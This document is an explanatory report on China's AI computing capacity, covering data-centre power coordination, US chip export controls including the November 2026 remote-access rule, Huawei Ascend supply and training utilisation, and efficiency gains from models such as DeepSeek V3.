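Computing-electricity coordination (算电协同) means planning and running data centres together with their power supply, above all wind and solar. It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2026. In an early example, the state power company China Huadian began a project in 2024 to supply data centres directly at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The first phase has 360 megawatts of wind and solar power on a dedicated line and supplies 43% of the centres' electricity. Two further phases, due in 2026, should raise this to more than 86% and support 48 EFLOPS of computing power.

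杨静 and 张昊哲 explain that a control room tracks wind, sun and computing load and combines this data with the weather forecast. When there is power to spare, the system charges the storage and runs computing jobs at full speed. When the wind drops, the storage discharges to fill the gap.

Projects like this could reverse the study's worst result. By its figures, the move from Beijing to Inner Mongolia would cut emissions if the western electricity emitted at most 85 grams more CO₂ per kWh than Beijing's. A centre that drew a fifth of its power from its own wind and solar farms and the rest from the regional grid would meet that condition.

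The timing of wind and solar power is harder to fix. Lü Zhiyong, who manages a data-centre park in Huailai, told Hebei Daily that wind and sun come and go while his centres need constant power. Operators in Yiwu, in Xinjiang, already shift non-urgent jobs to windy hours, but a large training run is a poor candidate for this. If the cluster in the example stopped for a quarter of the time, the run would take 23 days instead of 17. All the electricity for the run costs about 2.5 million yuan, or $350,000, at an assumed half a yuan per kWh. The chips would cost about $14 million for 17 days at the rate implied by Zheng Weimin's 2024 estimate of $2,500 per chip per month. A developer short of chips will therefore pay for storage or grid power rather than let them stand idle.

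## 2025 to December 2026: Chinese chips under tighter controls

Wu has said less about chips than about any other part of the computing problem. His reported speeches and interviews from 2025 and 2026 cover the national network, tokens and China's share of world capacity. The reports include no opinion from him on Huawei's Ascend chips, their software, very large clusters, open-source models or DeepSeek, though he may have discussed these elsewhere. His closest remark, made in September 2026 and carried by 每日经济新闻, was that using tokens efficiently is a better reason for pride than using many of them. His main recommendation, the dispatch platform he described to 张, could find users for idle Chinese chips but could not increase the number of chips.

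Jin (2025) reported in *Chinese Academy of Engineering Honors DeepSeek, Nvidia for AI Breakthroughs* that in October 2025 Wu's academy put DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on its list of the world's ten leading engineering achievements. The academy praised the models as a new approach under limited resources, and also listed an Nvidia chip. Wu may not share the academy's judgement.

### US policy after January 2025

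In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. It also added a control on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced models whose weights are kept private. China already faced strict controls, so the rule mattered to Chinese companies mainly because it covered other countries where they might buy or rent chips. Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

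Policy on direct sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, the slower chip designed for China. In July Nvidia said the US government would grant licences after all, and in August the company agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

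Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers applications to export chips like the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Five months later, 谢泽锋 (2026), in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, still described imports of high-end chips as obstructed.

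A company that can't import a chip can still rent one abroad over the internet. BIS restricted this in November 2026. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), this was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers these companies' subsidiaries.

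Morrison Foerster give the threshold for a significant volume as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Faster chips reach it sooner. About 330 of Nvidia's B200, at a TPP of roughly 36,000 each, would be enough.

A Chinese developer who rented 750 of the chips in the 17-day example would stay just within the limit, but the training run would take 231 days. If the same chips also reached 40% utilisation in inference, they could produce about 130 billion tokens a day for customers. China uses almost 4,000 times as many tokens a day. Under the limit, a developer could therefore run a small service but not train a large new model.

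The rule counts centres that share work over a network as one system, so a developer could not get around it by renting 750 chips at each of several connected centres. Unconnected centres count separately. They could still serve customers but could not easily share a training run.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopper or viewer sees. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS promises to decide applications case by case, so it is still unknown how many Chinese customers will lose access. BIS calls the control a logical extension of existing ones, but Morrison Foerster think some of its claims about the legal position of earlier data centres are open to dispute.

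A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, in which case the sale requires only reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The same document formally repeals the diffusion rule, but these provisions restore a small part of what that rule attempted.

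The document also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless this can be disproved in an accepted way. BIS reduced the ways of disproving it for designers in countries that need a licence. BIS had reason to worry about Chinese designers using foreign factories, since the research firm TechInsights found in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B contained a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan.

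### How much Huawei can supply

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September 2025 that the company was relying on clusters of its own lower-performance chips to reach similar computing power, according to Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). He also announced a three-year plan for new Ascend chips. Epoch AI, a research group, describes two versions of the first, the 950.

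| Chip | Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (operations per second) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The 950PR and 950DT share a processor but have different memory because they serve different stages of inference. The 950PR is designed for reading a request, when a model processes many tokens at once and mostly needs fast arithmetic. The 950DT is designed for writing the answer, when the model produces one token at a time and must fetch its active parameters from memory for each token. Fetching 100 gigabytes takes 63 milliseconds on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT, which Huawei had planned for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei designed its own memory for both chips, which reduces its exposure to the US controls on high-bandwidth memory.

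A year after the roadmap, Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, at least in the sales Huawei could count (梁卡尔, 2026, *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*). In 2024, foreign manufacturers still had nearly 70% of the market. But the sales comparison is weak evidence of quality, because Washington had kept Nvidia's best chips out and Beijing had discouraged purchases of the weaker ones. Huawei's count probably also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

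Xu said that Huawei sells every chip it can make and that China's leading laboratories now need clusters of around 200,000 chips to train their largest models. He expects supply to meet demand worldwide only around 2029, and perhaps later in China. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. That would fill three such clusters, with none left for other buyers.

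Other Chinese manufacturers add to the supply, mostly for inference. 谢泽锋 mentioned a plan to buy 50,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX (天数智芯) to run Doubao, the most widely used AI app in China. In October 2026 Iluvatar showed journalists its new Tiangai 300 performing as well as an H200, according to 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*. Iluvatar ran the demonstration itself and had an incentive to choose tasks that suited its chip. 雷峰网 thought manufacturers would now compete on whole-system efficiency, software and reliable delivery.

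Huawei trained its Pangu models on thousands of Ascend chips in 2025, so 谢泽锋's claim that Chinese chips could do only minor tasks in training was already too harsh in June 2026. Meituan has also turned to domestic chips for its LongCat-2.0 model, and Zhipu has done so for an inference cluster.

### The price of lower utilisation

In 2025, Huawei's engineers reported 30% utilisation when training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meta had reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on as many as 16,000 H100s. But the Llama model uses all its parameters for every token, while Pangu uses only some, which makes it harder to spread evenly over many chips.

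DeepSeek's V3 is a better comparison because it is built like Pangu. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800. By the rule of thumb, each chip did about 330 trillion useful operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at which an H800 is twice as fast, so the training used an even smaller share of the chip's capacity. Much of the difference between 30 and 40% may therefore come from the type of model. Only a test of the same model on both chips could separate the effect of the model from that of the chip.

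If utilisation in the 17-day example falls from 40 to 30%, whatever the cause, the same 10,000 chips need 23 days. Finishing in 17 days would take a third more chips. The Ascend 950 also has a lower peak speed than the chip in the example, which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 performs that many with 8-bit numbers and presumably half as many with 16-bit ones.

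| Peak speed at 16 bits | Utilisation | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed for 17 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 40% | 17 days | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 30% | 23 days | 13,300 |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 46 days | 26,700 |

A company with enough money and electricity can accept the figures in the last row, but they become a problem at the next size of model. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens would keep 200,000 such chips busy for 231 days, or about 116 if the developer could do all the work with 8-bit numbers. Xu's 200,000 chips are therefore near the minimum for such a model. These estimates assume that utilisation stays at 30% in a cluster more than thirty times the size of the one Huawei reported on.

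Keeping it there depends on the links. In most large systems, data passes from one network inside a cabinet to a different kind between cabinets, and each conversion takes time. Huawei uses one protocol, UnifiedBus, for both. The company told reporters that data crosses between the two levels in about 150 nanoseconds, a tenth of the usual delay, and that cabinets can exchange 800 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the 200 gigabytes of corrections that took 16 seconds to reach another province would take a quarter of a second. Xu conceded that Chinese manufacturing still limits the performance of individual chips, but claimed that Huawei leads the world in joining chips together. Outsiders have published little to confirm this at the scale of 200,000 chips.

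Software also affects utilisation. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, told the same reporters that new programming languages are closing the gap with Nvidia's CUDA and that leading laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. Zheng Weimin, the Tsinghua computer scientist, was more cautious in October 2026. 张晓慧 reported that he belongs to an alliance that is writing common libraries so that programmers don't have to adapt each program to every chip. Until such software is widespread, he advises training on one type of chip and mixing types only for inference. China has dozens of kinds of AI chip, so a developer can't work out how large a model it could train by adding up the national stock.

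### What efficient models save

DeepSeek reduced the amount of calculation instead of adding chips. Its V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many separate blocks of parameters. A small part of the model selects a few blocks to use for each token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the operations per token to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would require. At one byte per parameter, the whole model still takes up 671 gigabytes, so storing it in memory requires five Ascend 950DTs.

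Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory its parameters take up and the data that chips must exchange. It also doubles the speed of arithmetic on chips built for it. Rounding errors grow, so engineers keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Huawei's Ascend chips had no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers until the 950, so owners of older ones could not get the full benefit of DeepSeek's method.

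Several Chinese researchers saw these savings as a way around the controls. *DeepSeek 技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* (吴, 廖 and 赵, 2025) credits DeepSeek with thorough optimisation on relatively limited hardware. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025) describes the approach as using software to make up for hardware. The computer scientist Li Guojie, another member of Wu Hequan's academy, went further, arguing in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025) that DeepSeek had disproved the belief that AI can be developed only with huge computing power and investment. He still expected computing power to grow, though at a more rational pace.

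Growth since then has been rapid. Anjney Midha of the American investment firm a16z predicted this in early 2025, saying in 新民周刊 (2025) that if each chip delivers ten times as much, companies will do more with the same resources and keep buying. Midha invests in AI companies, but Chinese figures support his prediction. By the end of June 2026, daily token use was more than three and a half times its March level. Even if the computing needed per token had halved, total computing would have grown by almost 80%. Falling prices explain part of the growth, as Wu said. Developers also spend their savings on larger models. According to 谢泽锋, DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3.

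Even with this growth, efficiency still helps a country that is short of chips. China gets far more answers from each chip than it did in 2024, but the shortage persists because cheaper answers attract more customers.

### Can Huawei catch up?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He expected the total computing power of Huawei's output, which depends on both the speed and the number of its chips, to fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The 950's speed supports his argument. Its TPP is about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and less than a quarter of the B200's. Huawei would need four or five 950s to replace one B200, and the factories that make them cannot buy the best equipment. Xu's remarks about supply support McGuire's argument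 about the number of chips.

However, Chinese developers don't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to build competitive models. 谢泽锋 said V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and blamed the shortage of high-end chips. But the controls were by then more than three and a half years old, so a gap of eight months could also mean that the shortage is manageable. The gap is a poor measure of what Chinese chips alone can do, because it was kept small partly by Nvidia chips that companies stockpiled or rented abroad.

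The case that China can manage inference is already strong, because several manufacturers sell usable chips, customers can mix them, and efficient models need fewer of them. McGuire's argument still holds for frontier training, because it takes hundreds of thousands of matching chips in one place and Huawei is the only Chinese company that has offered clusters of that size. The November 2026 rule adds to the pressure on training. Developers who lose rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore will have to compete for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei already sells all it can make.
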